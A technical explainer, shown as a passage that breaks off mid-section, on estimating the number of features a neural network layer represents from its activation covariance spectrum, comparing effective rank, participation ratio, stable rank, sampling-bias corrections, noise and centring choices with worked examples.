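# Estimating how many features a neural network represents from the eigenvalues of its activation covariance

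## Features, activations and the covariance spectrum

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. These numbers carry information about properties of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or whether a sentence is in French. Researchers who study the insides of networks call such properties features, and one family of methods for estimating how many a layer represents comes from classical statistics. These methods involve running the network on many inputs, computing the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, and counting the large eigenvalues. The calculation takes little compute and needs no labels, but it gives the number of features only under certain conditions, which real networks often don't meet.

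### Activations and the additive model

A layer of width $m$ has $m$ units and assigns each input a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers, which is a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. In a language model, a layer produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads.

"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They lean towards the third but admit that it is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects the count. Under the first definition, the number of features is not finite, because "cat plus car" is as much a function of the input as "cat" is. The second excludes properties that a network has learned but humans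 don't understand. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) keep the first definition but fix a list of features in advance. They can then ask precisely how many of the listed features a layer holds.

A workable middle course takes a feature to be a property of the input that the network represents, and then spells out what representing amounts to. The usual way to spell it out is an additive model:

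$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the given input (zero if the feature is absent), $w_i$ is a fixed vector called the feature direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the features don't account for, usually called noise. In an example from Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek's *Decomposing Activations into Features* (2023), the sum for a picture of a dog might contain a dog-fur direction, a grassy-texture direction and a partial-nose direction. If the feature directions are the columns of an $m$ by $n$ matrix $W$, the model can be written as $h = Wf + \varepsilon$.

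The claim that trained networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the pixels or words. Their evidence for the hypothesis includes word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". They also give a structural argument. A typical layer starts with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

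### From the model to the covariance

Let $\bar h$ be the average activation vector over the inputs. The representation covariance is

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[(h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^\top\right],$$

an $m$ by $m$ matrix with the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Under the additive model, $h - \bar h = W(f - \bar f) + (\varepsilon - \bar\varepsilon)$. Multiplying this by its own transpose gives four terms. The two that mix features with noise average to zero, provided the noise is uncorrelated with the features. $W$ is the same for every input, so it comes outside the average, and what remains is

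$$C = W\,\Sigma_f\,W^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon,$$

where $\Sigma_f$ is the $n$ by $n$ covariance matrix of the feature values and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise. If the features are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_f$ is diagonal and the first term becomes a plain sum, $\sum_i \mathrm{var}(f_i)\, w_i w_i^\top$. Each feature then adds its own variance along its own direction.

The same formula appears in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto derive it and call the unconstrained version of the model "massively non-identifiable". For any invertible $n$ by $n$ matrix $A$, the directions $WA$ with feature covariance $A^{-1}\Sigma_f A^{-\top}$ produce exactly the same $C$, so the covariance alone does not determine the feature directions. It may still be possible to recover $n$, because all of these alternatives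 use $n$ features.

For a vector $a$ of length one, the variance of the activations along $a$ is $a^\top C a$, where $C$ is the activation covariance matrix. Jolliffe and Cadima show in *Principal component analysis* (2016) that maximising this variance leads to the equation $Ca = \lambda a$, so the direction of greatest variance is an eigenvector of $C$, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The next eigenvector has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on for all $m$ dimensions. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the units and, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum.

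Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first eigenvalue accounts for 78.8% of the variance and corresponds to overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and reflects shape. Almost all the variation in the nine measurements therefore lies in two dimensions.

### A case where the count is right

Take a layer of three units and two uncorrelated features, with directions

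$$w_1 = \tfrac13(2, 2, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac13(1, -2, 2).$$

Both have length one and they are perpendicular. Let the feature values have variances 18 and 9, and let there be no noise. The covariance is

$$C = 18\,w_1w_1^\top + 9\,w_2w_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 & 6 \\ 6 & 12 & 0 \\ 6 & 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three units vary, with variances 9, 12 and 6, and it is not obvious from the matrix entries that there are only two features. The eigenvalues are 18, 9 and 0. The two non-zero eigenvalues are the variances of the two features, and their eigenvectors are the feature directions. The zero eigenvalue belongs to $\tfrac13(2,-1,-2)$, the only direction along which the activations do not vary.

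Adding noise of variance 0.5 in every direction changes the spectrum to 18.5, 9.5 and 0.5. No eigenvalue is now zero, so the analyst has to either judge the third to be noise or replace the hard count with a soft one that gives small eigenvalues little weight.

Trained networks can come close to this ideal. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew points uniformly from a square and used a fixed random map to scramble each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers. They then trained a small nonlinear network with a layer 1,024 units wide to recover the coordinates. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the top two eigenvalues carried 99.57% of the variance, and the rest were smaller by several orders of magnitude. Counting the large eigenvalues would therefore have given the correct number of features, two.

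In the same experiment, a linear readout could recover both coordinates almost perfectly from a layer of that width even before training. Yet the top two eigenvalues of the untrained network held only about 25% of the variance, and the spectrum tailed off smoothly over hundreds of components. Both networks carried the same two variables in linearly readable form, but in the untrained one $\varepsilon$ was large and consisted of nonlinear functions of those variables rather than random noise. Training without weight decay gave an intermediate result, with 78% of the variance linear in the coordinates, compared with 99% when weight decay was used. The clean spectrum therefore depended partly on weight decay as well as the number of variables.

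### The assumptions

The three-unit example relied on six assumptions.

- Features are linear, with one fixed direction each. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes instead that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, in which case a single feature can produce several eigenvalues.
- Feature values are uncorrelated. In ordinary text they are not: Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give the example of "December" and "Christmas".
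- Feature directions are orthogonal. Eigenvectors of a covariance matrix always are, whereas features in practice often overlap, a mismatch that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists among the weaknesses of the method.
- There are no more features than dimensions, since an $m$ by $m$ matrix has only $m$ eigenvalues to count.
- The features have comparable variances. An on-off feature that is active on one input in 10,000 has about 1/2,500 of the variance of an equally strong feature that is active on half of them.
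- The noise is small next to the weakest feature.

Without noise, the second and third assumptions could be dropped and the number of non-zero eigenvalues would still be $n$, as long as the feature directions are linearly independent and no feature's value is an exact linear combination of the others. Only the sizes of the eigenvalues would change. Two uncorrelated features of equal variance $v$, along unit directions whose cosine is $c$, give eigenvalues $v(1+c)$ and $v(1-c)$. At $c = 0.9$ these are $1.9v$ and $0.1v$, and a modest amount of noise is enough to hide the smaller one, so that the two features are counted as one. Overlap between feature directions therefore reduces the margin over noise that the second and third assumptions are meant to provide.

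### Superposition

Most researchers now doubt the fourth assumption, at least for language models. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

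Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature direction must have a non-zero inner product with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. They include the second condition because overlap alone is easy to achieve, for example with five directions in a plane. Taken literally, the conditions also admit small sets of overlapping features that would fit within the width. Superposition makes an eigenvalue count unreliable when $n > m$.

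*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active. It explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance, however rare the features are. The layer's covariance has only one eigenvalue, so no estimate based on its spectrum can give the correct count of two features.

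How closely real layers resemble this is partly an empirical question. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) takes the typical case to be far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Hänni and colleagues treated the question as open in 2023. They considered principal component analysis and related methods appropriate if there are few features, and sparse methods appropriate if there are many.

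### What "how many features" can mean

Shi and colleagues conclude that the question of how many features a model has needs reformulating before anyone can answer it, because "number of features" can mean several different quantities. The number represented is $n$, the number of terms in the additive model, whether or not anything can read them back. The number readable depends on the decoder and the tolerance, as the one-dimensional example shows, and Garg and colleagues prove that reading the same sparse features takes a wider layer if the decoder has to be linear. The number computed includes only features that a network can calculate with as well as store. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives an upper limit near the square of the width for this number, whereas the number that can be stored may be exponential in the width. The number found by a dictionary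 is the number of working units, or latents, in a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rebuild the activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary.

An eigenvalue count is defined as the number of dimensions in which the activations vary appreciably, not as any of these. It equals the number of represented features when the six assumptions hold.

### Why people want the number

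One reason to estimate $n$ is to measure how many of a network's features a sparse autoencoder has found. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. All three explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2%, 35% and 65% of their latents never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million active latents. The number of active latents rose more than tenfold as the dictionary grew, and the paper describes its inventory of features as incomplete. We can't tell how incomplete it is without an independent estimate of $n$.

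The same gap makes it hard to choose a dictionary size. Hänni and colleagues note that on a real network the size has to be set without access to the true features, and that one can believe there are more than $m$ of them without knowing how many more. Older methods have the same problem. Hänni and colleagues describe a study of the chess program AlphaZero that used non-negative matrix factorisation to split 256-dimensional activations into 36 features, a number its researchers chose after trying a range of others. The features this method finds when set to one number are not guaranteed to reappear when it is set to another, so choosing the wrong number can also produce the wrong features.

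Comparing networks also requires a feature count. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training, which hardens a network against inputs altered to fool it, works by reducing superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to count each network's features before and after this training, and found that the count could rise or fall depending on the task's difficulty and the network's capacity.

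Dictionaries of this kind require a lot of computing power. Shi and colleagues report that one set, covering every layer of two mid-sized Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Computing a covariance matrix takes only one pass over the activations, and an ordinary computer can find its eigenvalues in under a minute if the activations have a few thousand dimensions.

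## Effective rank and its sampling error

On the noisy spectrum of the three-unit example (18.5, 9.5 and 0.5), counting the non-zero eigenvalues gives three, while two common soft counts give 1.88 and 2.05, close to the true number of features. There are several soft counts, which disagree with each other, sometimes by a lot, and all depend on how many inputs the analyst runs through the network.

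### From exact rank to soft counts

The exact rank of a covariance matrix is its number of non-zero eigenvalues. On a computer, rounding error inflates this count by leaving tiny non-zero values where there should be zeros. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard correction, which uses the singular values of the data matrix (one row per input, one column per unit). If each column has mean zero, these are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, up to a common factor. The correction treats a singular value as zero if it is smaller than the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times about $10^{-7}$. For 25,600 inputs and 2,048 units, the cut-off is 0.26% of the largest singular value. This cut-off removes rounding error, but ordinary noise in the activations can easily exceed it.

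Roy and Vetterli had a different reason for wanting a soft count when they wrote *The Effective Rank* (2007). Many signal-processing algorithms adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank, and it is hard to minimise a quantity that moves only in whole steps. They proposed a real-valued version. In terms of covariance eigenvalues, the first step is to divide each eigenvalue by the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, so that the shares add up to one like probabilities. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

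$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, each nonzero share is $1/k$, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective rank is exactly $k$. For the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1), the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75 \ln 2$, or about 1.21, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$, compared with an exact rank of 4.

The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms:

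$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}.$$

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits the participation ratio to Bell and Dean, who used it in 1970 to study the vibrations of atoms in glass, and to a 2017 paper by Gao and colleagues on recordings from many neurons. For eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1), the ratio is $8^2/(16+4+1+1) = 64/22 = 2.91$. You can compute it without eigenvalues by dividing the square of the total variance by the sum of the squares of all the entries of $C$.

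The stable rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which here is $8/4 = 2$. Rudelson and Vershynin used it in 2007, under the name "numerical rank", to work out how many rows of a large matrix are enough to approximate the whole. It also takes little computation. A post on the mathematics blog kexue.fm explains that the trace can be calculated from the squared entries of the data matrix, so only the largest singular value has to be computed.

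All four counts belong to one family, which the documentation of the DRIADA software package, *Effective Dimensionality Estimation*, describes in terms of Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with an adjustable order $q$:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the exact rank, the limit $q \to 1$ gives the effective rank, $q = 2$ (the package's default) gives the participation ratio, and $q \to \infty$ gives the stable rank. $D_q$ never increases with $q$, so the exact rank is the largest of the four and the stable rank the smallest, and they agree only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

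The differences are modest for short spectra but become large when the spectrum has a long tail. For example, a layer of width 1,000 with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000 has an exact rank of 1,000, an effective rank of 180, a participation ratio of 34 and a stable rank of 7.5. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* attributes the gap between effective rank and participation ratio to entropy being more sensitive to the tail than a ratio of squares is. All four numbers are correct, but "the effective dimensionality of the layer" means little unless the formula is given.

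### The power-law exponent

Another way to summarise a spectrum is by how fast it falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, find that language-model activations have heavy-tailed spectra, which they describe by a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

This power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a plot of $\ln \lambda_i$ against $\ln i$. The larger α is, the faster the eigenvalues fall and the fewer dimensions hold most of the variance. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Stringer and colleagues measured how the spectrum decays in mouse visual cortex in 2019. Agrawal, Ghosh and colleagues applied it to artificial networks in 2022 under the name α-ReQ.

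The exponent α measures how fast the eigenvalues decay, not how many dimensions there are. A least-squares line through the four points of (4, 2, 1, 1) gives α = 1.08, and the number of dimensions cannot be recovered from that value. Li and colleagues point out that, unlike the effective rank, α does not change with a layer's width. Extending the spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3, … from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions leaves α at 1 but raises the effective rank from 180 to 425 and the participation ratio from 34 to 48. This makes α useful for comparing layers of different widths, but converting it to a number of dimensions would require the width and a choice of where to stop counting.

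It also depends on the spectrum roughly following a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that α-ReQ relies on strong assumptions that are known to fail when a representation has collapsed, meaning that its activations have shrunk into a small part of the available space. A single slope describes such a spectrum badly, because a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are very small. Entropy and the participation ratio remain well defined whatever the spectrum's shape.

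### Different formulas under one name

Published values of effective rank may not be comparable, because papers apply the formula to different quantities. Garrido and colleagues, who named the measure RankMe in machine learning, compute it from the singular values of the data matrix, whereas Li and colleagues use the same name for the version based on covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes a spectrum more even, which raises the effective rank. For eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1), the singular values are in the proportions 2 : 1.41 : 1 : 1, and the effective rank rises from 3.36 to 3.83.

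The stable rank has a similar ambiguity. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, and the matrix can be either the data matrix or the covariance matrix. For the data matrix, this equals the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is 2 for eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1). For the covariance matrix, it equals $\sum_i \lambda_i^2/\lambda_1^2$, which is 1.375 for the same eigenvalues. *TGO-I* (Kapil and Upla, 2026), a study of a vision transformer, uses the covariance version.

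Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe to choose between training runs of self-supervised image models, not to count features. These models learn without labels, so the researchers wanted a score that needed none. They tested it on 110 models from five training methods, using 11 datasets. Within a method, a higher rank generally went with better performance on later tasks, although in one case (the VICReg method on photographs of cars) the best model did not have the highest rank. They warn against using the score to compare runs of different methods. A score can be useful for choosing between runs even if its value is not a count of anything in particular.

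### Evenly used dimensions, weighted by variance

Now take a layer with ten uncorrelated features, along ten perpendicular directions, and no noise. One feature has variance 100 and the other nine have variance 1. A linear readout could recover all ten perfectly. The eigenvalues are the ten variances, so the exact rank is 10, but the participation ratio is

$$\frac{(100 + 9)^2}{100^2 + 9} = \frac{11{,}881}{10{,}009} = 1.19,$$

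and the effective rank is 1.59. The large feature holds 92% of the variance, and the soft counts come out close to one.

| Measure | Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 100 and nine 1s | 1, 1/2, …, 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of $\lambda_i > 0$ | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$ | 3.36 | 1.59 | 180 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$ | 2.91 | 1.19 | 34 |
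| Stable rank | $\sum \lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 2 | 1.09 | 7.5 |

For uncorrelated features along perpendicular directions, one can write the participation ratio as

$$\frac{n}{1 + s^2/\bar v^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the feature variances and $s$ is their standard deviation. It equals $n$ only if all features have the same variance. In the ten-feature case $\bar v = 10.9$ and $s^2 = 882$, so the denominator is 8.42. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, puts the definition in words that cover the whole family: the measures give the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance along each. In other words, they count evenly used dimensions, weighted by variance.

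That weighting is a serious problem for rare features. Suppose a layer of width 2,000 represents 100 on-off features that are each active on half of the inputs, and another 1,000 that are each active on one input in 10,000, all equally strong, uncorrelated and perpendicular. The participation ratio is 100.8, so the thousand rare features together add less than one to it. They add only about 3.6 to the effective rank. Using singular values helps a little with this kind of unevenness. In the ten-feature case, it raises the effective rank from 1.59 to about 5.7, which is still below ten.

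Standardising each variable before taking the participation ratio puts all the variables on the same scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this for survey data, comparing 12,442 people's answers to 15 questions with the answers two language models gave in their place. The overall variance of the answers differs between the people and the models. Standardising removes that difference, so the ratio reflects only how the answers vary together.

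In a neural network, standardising the units works only if each feature has its own unit. In that case, standardising the ten-feature layer makes every variance equal to one, and the participation ratio becomes 10. It fails, for example, when a layer of two units represents two features with variances 100 and 1 along the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both units have variance 50.5, so standardising only divides the whole matrix by 50.5, and the participation ratio stays at 1.02. The analyst would need to rescale the features instead, which requires already knowing their directions. Rescaling along the eigenvectors doesn't help either, because it makes every non-zero eigenvalue equal, so the participation ratio becomes the exact rank, which also counts noise directions.

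The same weighting makes changes in these measures hard to interpret. Kapil and Upla trained a vision transformer on 100 classes of images and found that the effective rank rose over training in nearly every layer. They suggest that the vectors for different image patches may have become more distinct, that the network may have learned more meaningful features, or that it may have reorganised the same information with less redundancy. Only the second explanation would mean more features, and they acknowledge that their measurements do not test for semantic content. A fourth possibility is that the variances of existing features became more equal, which would raise the effective rank without changing what the layer represents.

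### Bias from too few inputs

So far the eigenvalues have been those of the true covariance, which nobody has. An analyst estimates $C$ from $N$ inputs, and the soft counts of the estimated matrix tend to be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out by how much for the participation ratio. They treat the data as a random sample of $N$ inputs and $Q$ neurons from a much larger table, as in a brain recording, where electrodes reach only some of the cells. The average of one over the naive estimate is then approximately

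$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{truth}}.$$

The three numbers combine like resistors in parallel, so the smallest has the most effect on the estimate. If the true effective rank is 100, a sample of 100 inputs and 100 neurons gives an estimate of only about 33.

In an artificial network, the analyst can usually record every unit of a layer, so the $1/Q$ term disappears. If the true participation ratio is 100, the estimate is then about 50 from 100 inputs and 90 from 900. In general, when the number of inputs is $k$ times the true ratio, the estimate is $k/(k+1)$ of the true ratio, so getting within 5% requires 19 times as many inputs as the true ratio.

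Suppose all units are observed and the activations have mean zero. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activation vectors of two inputs drawn independently. The denominator of the participation ratio, $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$, equals the average of $(h \cdot h')^2$. If all activation vectors have the same length, the participation ratio is one over the average squared cosine between two random inputs' activation vectors. For example, vectors spread evenly over 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average squared cosine of 0.01, so their participation ratio is 100.

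The naive formula takes this average over all $N^2$ pairs in the sample, and in $N$ of those pairs an input is paired with itself. The squared cosine of a vector with itself is 1, a hundred times the correct average. The estimate of the average squared cosine becomes

$$\left(1 - \frac1N\right)\frac{1}{\text{truth}} + \frac1N.$$

With a true effective rank of 100 and 100 inputs, this is 0.0199, and its reciprocal is about 50. The terms with a repeated index add $1/N$ regardless of data quality. Each squared dot product is also a sum over pairs of neurons, so when the neurons are a sample too, the terms that pair a neuron with itself add $1/Q$ in the same way.

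The law assumes that the sample sizes and the true value are large and that all inputs produce activation vectors of about the same length. If the lengths vary, Chun and colleagues replace $N$ with $N\psi$, where $\psi$ is the square of the average squared length divided by the average fourth power of the length. $\psi$ acts as the effective fraction of inputs. If one input in ten produces almost all of the activity, and those inputs have similar lengths, $\psi$ is about 0.1. Then 900 inputs count as only about 90, and the estimate for a true value of 100 is about 47, compared with 90 if all the lengths were equal.

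Correcting the estimate by solving the law for the true value is unstable when there are few inputs. With 50 inputs, a naive estimate of 45 implies a true value of 450, while 44 implies 367 and 46 implies 575. When the naive estimate is close to the number of inputs, it shows little more than that the true value is considerably larger.

### The corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues instead leave out the terms that cause the problem. With all units observed and mean zero, their correction amounts to

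$$\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} |h_i|^2\,|h_j|^2}{\sum_{i \neq j} (h_i \cdot h_j)^2},$$

where both sums run only over pairs of different inputs. Since different inputs are independent draws, the average of each sum over distinct pairs is correct at any sample size. If the neurons are a sample too, the sums also skip the terms in which a neuron index repeats.

Centring complicates this because the mean is computed from the same inputs, which brings back the repeated indices. The full formula therefore includes products over three and four different inputs and needs at least four inputs. A program can compute the ordinary sums and subtract the terms with repeated indices instead of looping over all the combinations, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

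Some bias remains, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased. Chun and colleagues show that the bias they remove grows roughly with the square of the true dimensionality. The leading term of the remaining bias grows in proportion to the dimensionality, and it is zero if every input has the same average squared dot product with the others.

They first tested the estimator on synthetic data with a true participation ratio of 50. Each activation was the dot product of two random vectors with 50 components, one for the input and one for the neuron, plus noise of variance 0.2. They varied the number of inputs with 100 neurons, then the number of neurons with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of both, apart from a very small bias in the smallest samples. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law gives a naive estimate of about 29, ignoring the noise.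 On recordings from the visual systems of mice, macaques and humans, where the true value is unknown, the corrected estimate changed less than the others as they removed data.

The language-model test used the base version of Llama 3, with 4,096 units per layer. The inputs were 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Kazakh. Chun and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each sentence, estimated the participation ratio for each language and averaged the results. Correcting for repeated inputs alone did as well as the full correction, while correcting for repeated neurons alone did no better than the naive formula, as one would expect when every unit is recorded.

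They then kept only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. No naive estimate could then exceed 47, because 48 centred vectors span at most 47 dimensions. The naive values were far too low, but they still rose towards the middle of the network and fell after it. The corrected values also showed finer differences between layers. The naive values missed these because, under the law, true values of 100 and 200 give estimates of about 32 and 39 with 48 inputs, a difference of only about 20%. Sampling error can therefore hide a real difference between two layers even if both use the same inputs.

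The correction assumes that inputs are independent draws, which is easy to violate. For example, Kapil and Upla compute each covariance from 197,000 vectors, but these are 197 tokens from each of 1,000 images, and vectors from the same image are likely to be similar. Skipping only the pairs of a vector with itself would still include pairs of different vectors from the same image. It is safer to skip all pairs from the same image or, for text, the same document.

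Even a large sample can misrepresent the intended population of inputs. Chun and colleagues give a version of the estimator that weights inputs by how common they are in that population relative to the sample, for example to undo an imbalance between categories of images. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of input that the sample lacks altogether. Neither the correction nor the weighting changes what the formula measures, so the corrected estimate for the ten-feature layer still approaches 1.19 rather than 10.

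### Noise that raises the count

Noise raises the participation ratio and the effective rank, whereas a small sample lowers them. If a layer of width 1,000 has ten perpendicular features of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.01 in every direction, the noise makes up half of the total variance, because it is small in each direction but present in all 1,000. It raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39 and the effective rank from 10 to 194. Some methods avoid this by discarding every eigenvalue below a noise edge, the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce, but soft counts like these two include all of the noise.

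Chun and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by recording the same neurons on the same inputs in two trials. In each product of four activations, they take two factors from each trial. Noise that averages to zero and is independent between the trials then drops out when the products are averaged, whether it adds to the signal or multiplies it, but noise that the trials share, such as a slow drift in the recording equipment, remains. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same method to get an unbiased estimate of a distance between two representations.

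A trained network with no random components gives the same activations every time it processes an input, so running it twice adds no information. The "noise" $\varepsilon$ in the additive model is often repeatable too. For example, a second trial in Kutluozen and colleagues' untrained network would have produced exactly the same $\varepsilon$.

Sampling noise does arise, however, when the analyst averages over contexts. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a small language model of width 768 that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data. To see how a layer represents a token, Oskin put the token at a fixed position in several texts and averaged the activations. Oskin then measured the layer's variety by the participation ratio of these averages across tokens. Averaged over the first five layers, the ratio was between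 98 and 107 in the five copies that trained properly and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed.

Two errors push such a figure in opposite directions. First, each average still contains some noise from the particular texts, which adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue and raises the participation ratio towards 768. That amount depends on how much a token's activations vary with context, which differed between the copies by a factor of 700, so this error alone could in principle have produced a difference between models. Second, the eigenvalues of a sample covariance are more spread out than the true ones, which lowers the ratio, most of all where the true ratio is highest.

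Oskin's remedy is to split the texts into two halves and average within each half separately. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the centred averages for token $t$ from the two halves and $V$ is the number of tokens, the cross-covariance is

$$M = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t a_t\, b_t^\top,$$

and the participation ratio comes from its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(M + M^\top)$. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it adds nothing to $M$ on average. The change moved every model's value by less than one unit. The gap between the models that trained properly and those that failed was therefore not a product of noise in the averages.

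Oskin offers the split as a correction for both errors, but the argument covers only the upward one. The two halves use the same tokens, so squaring $M$ still pairs each token with itself, which is the repeated index that Chun and colleagues identified. The sum also needs to run over distinct tokens if the tokens are a sample from a larger vocabulary, but not if they are the whole set of interest, since there is then no token sampling to correct for.

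### What centring changes

Some analyses do not centre the activations (subtract the mean vector $\bar h$) and instead use the average of $hh^\top$, which equals $C + \bar h \bar h^\top$. The extra term adds the squared length of the mean along the mean's direction, and this can be very large. If there are again ten features of variance 1, and the mean is perpendicular to all of them with a squared length of 90, the participation ratio is 10 with centring. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 90 and ten 1s, and the ratio falls to 1.23. The layer represents the same features in both cases, and the ratio differs only because of the mean, which carries no information about which input the network received.

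*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which examines how similar the open-ended outputs of language models are, reports effective rank and participation ratio after centring. It finds that both are smaller without centring because the mean direction dominates. Its main comparisons come out the same way with or without centring, but this need not hold for two networks whose mean vectors differ in length. Garrido and colleagues apply RankMe to the data matrix without centring, so its values combine the mean offset with the variation around the mean.

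The activations can also be centred in two ways. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs gives the covariance, and Chun and colleagues call the resulting participation ratio the task dimensionality. Subtracting each input's mean over the units gives what they call the neuron dimensionality. The two values generally differ. Centring over units removes only the part of each activation vector that is equal across all units, so an offset that varies from unit to unit remains and can still dominate the spectrum. Centring over inputs is the suitable choice for studying which properties of the input a layer represents.

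When a data set contains groups, the analyst also has to choose which mean to subtract. Chun and colleagues centred each language separately in the Llama test, which removed any constant difference between languages, such as that between French and Korean activations. Subtracting one overall mean from the pooled nine languages would have kept those differences, which can raise the exact rank by as many as eight. If they were large, they could also have lowered the participation ratio by accounting for most of the variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes the measures within groups, between groups and on the pooled data, and notes that the first two do not generally add up to the third. Whether language identity should count as a feature depends on the question, but analysts often decide this without noticing when they choose which mean to subtract.

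## Spectral gaps and noise thresholds

Soft counts return fractions, such as 1.88 for the noisy three-unit example. Many analysts want a whole number, so they choose a cut-off and count the eigenvalues above it. Some rules place the cut-off at a sudden drop in the spectrum. Others set it at the largest eigenvalue that noise alone could produce. Classifiers with few classes are good for testing these rules because the correct count is known in advance.

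### Rules that look for a drop

The simplest rule subtracts each eigenvalue from the one before it and cuts at the largest difference. For the spectrum 18.5, 9.5 and 0.5, both differences are 9, so the rule gives no unique answer. The ratios between consecutive eigenvalues are 1.9 and 19, so cutting at the largest ratio correctly gives two features.

The difference rule measures drops in absolute variance, so the few largest eigenvalues usually decide the result. In the earlier ten-feature layer, one feature has variance 100 and the other nine have variance 1. The largest difference is the 99 between the first and second eigenvalues, so the rule returns one. The ratio rule can find all ten features, but only when noise is very low. If noise adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue, the ratio after the tenth is 1.01/0.01 = 101 and the ratio after the first is 100.01/1.01, or about 99. If noise adds 0.02,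 these ratios become 51 and about 98, and the rule returns one instead of ten.

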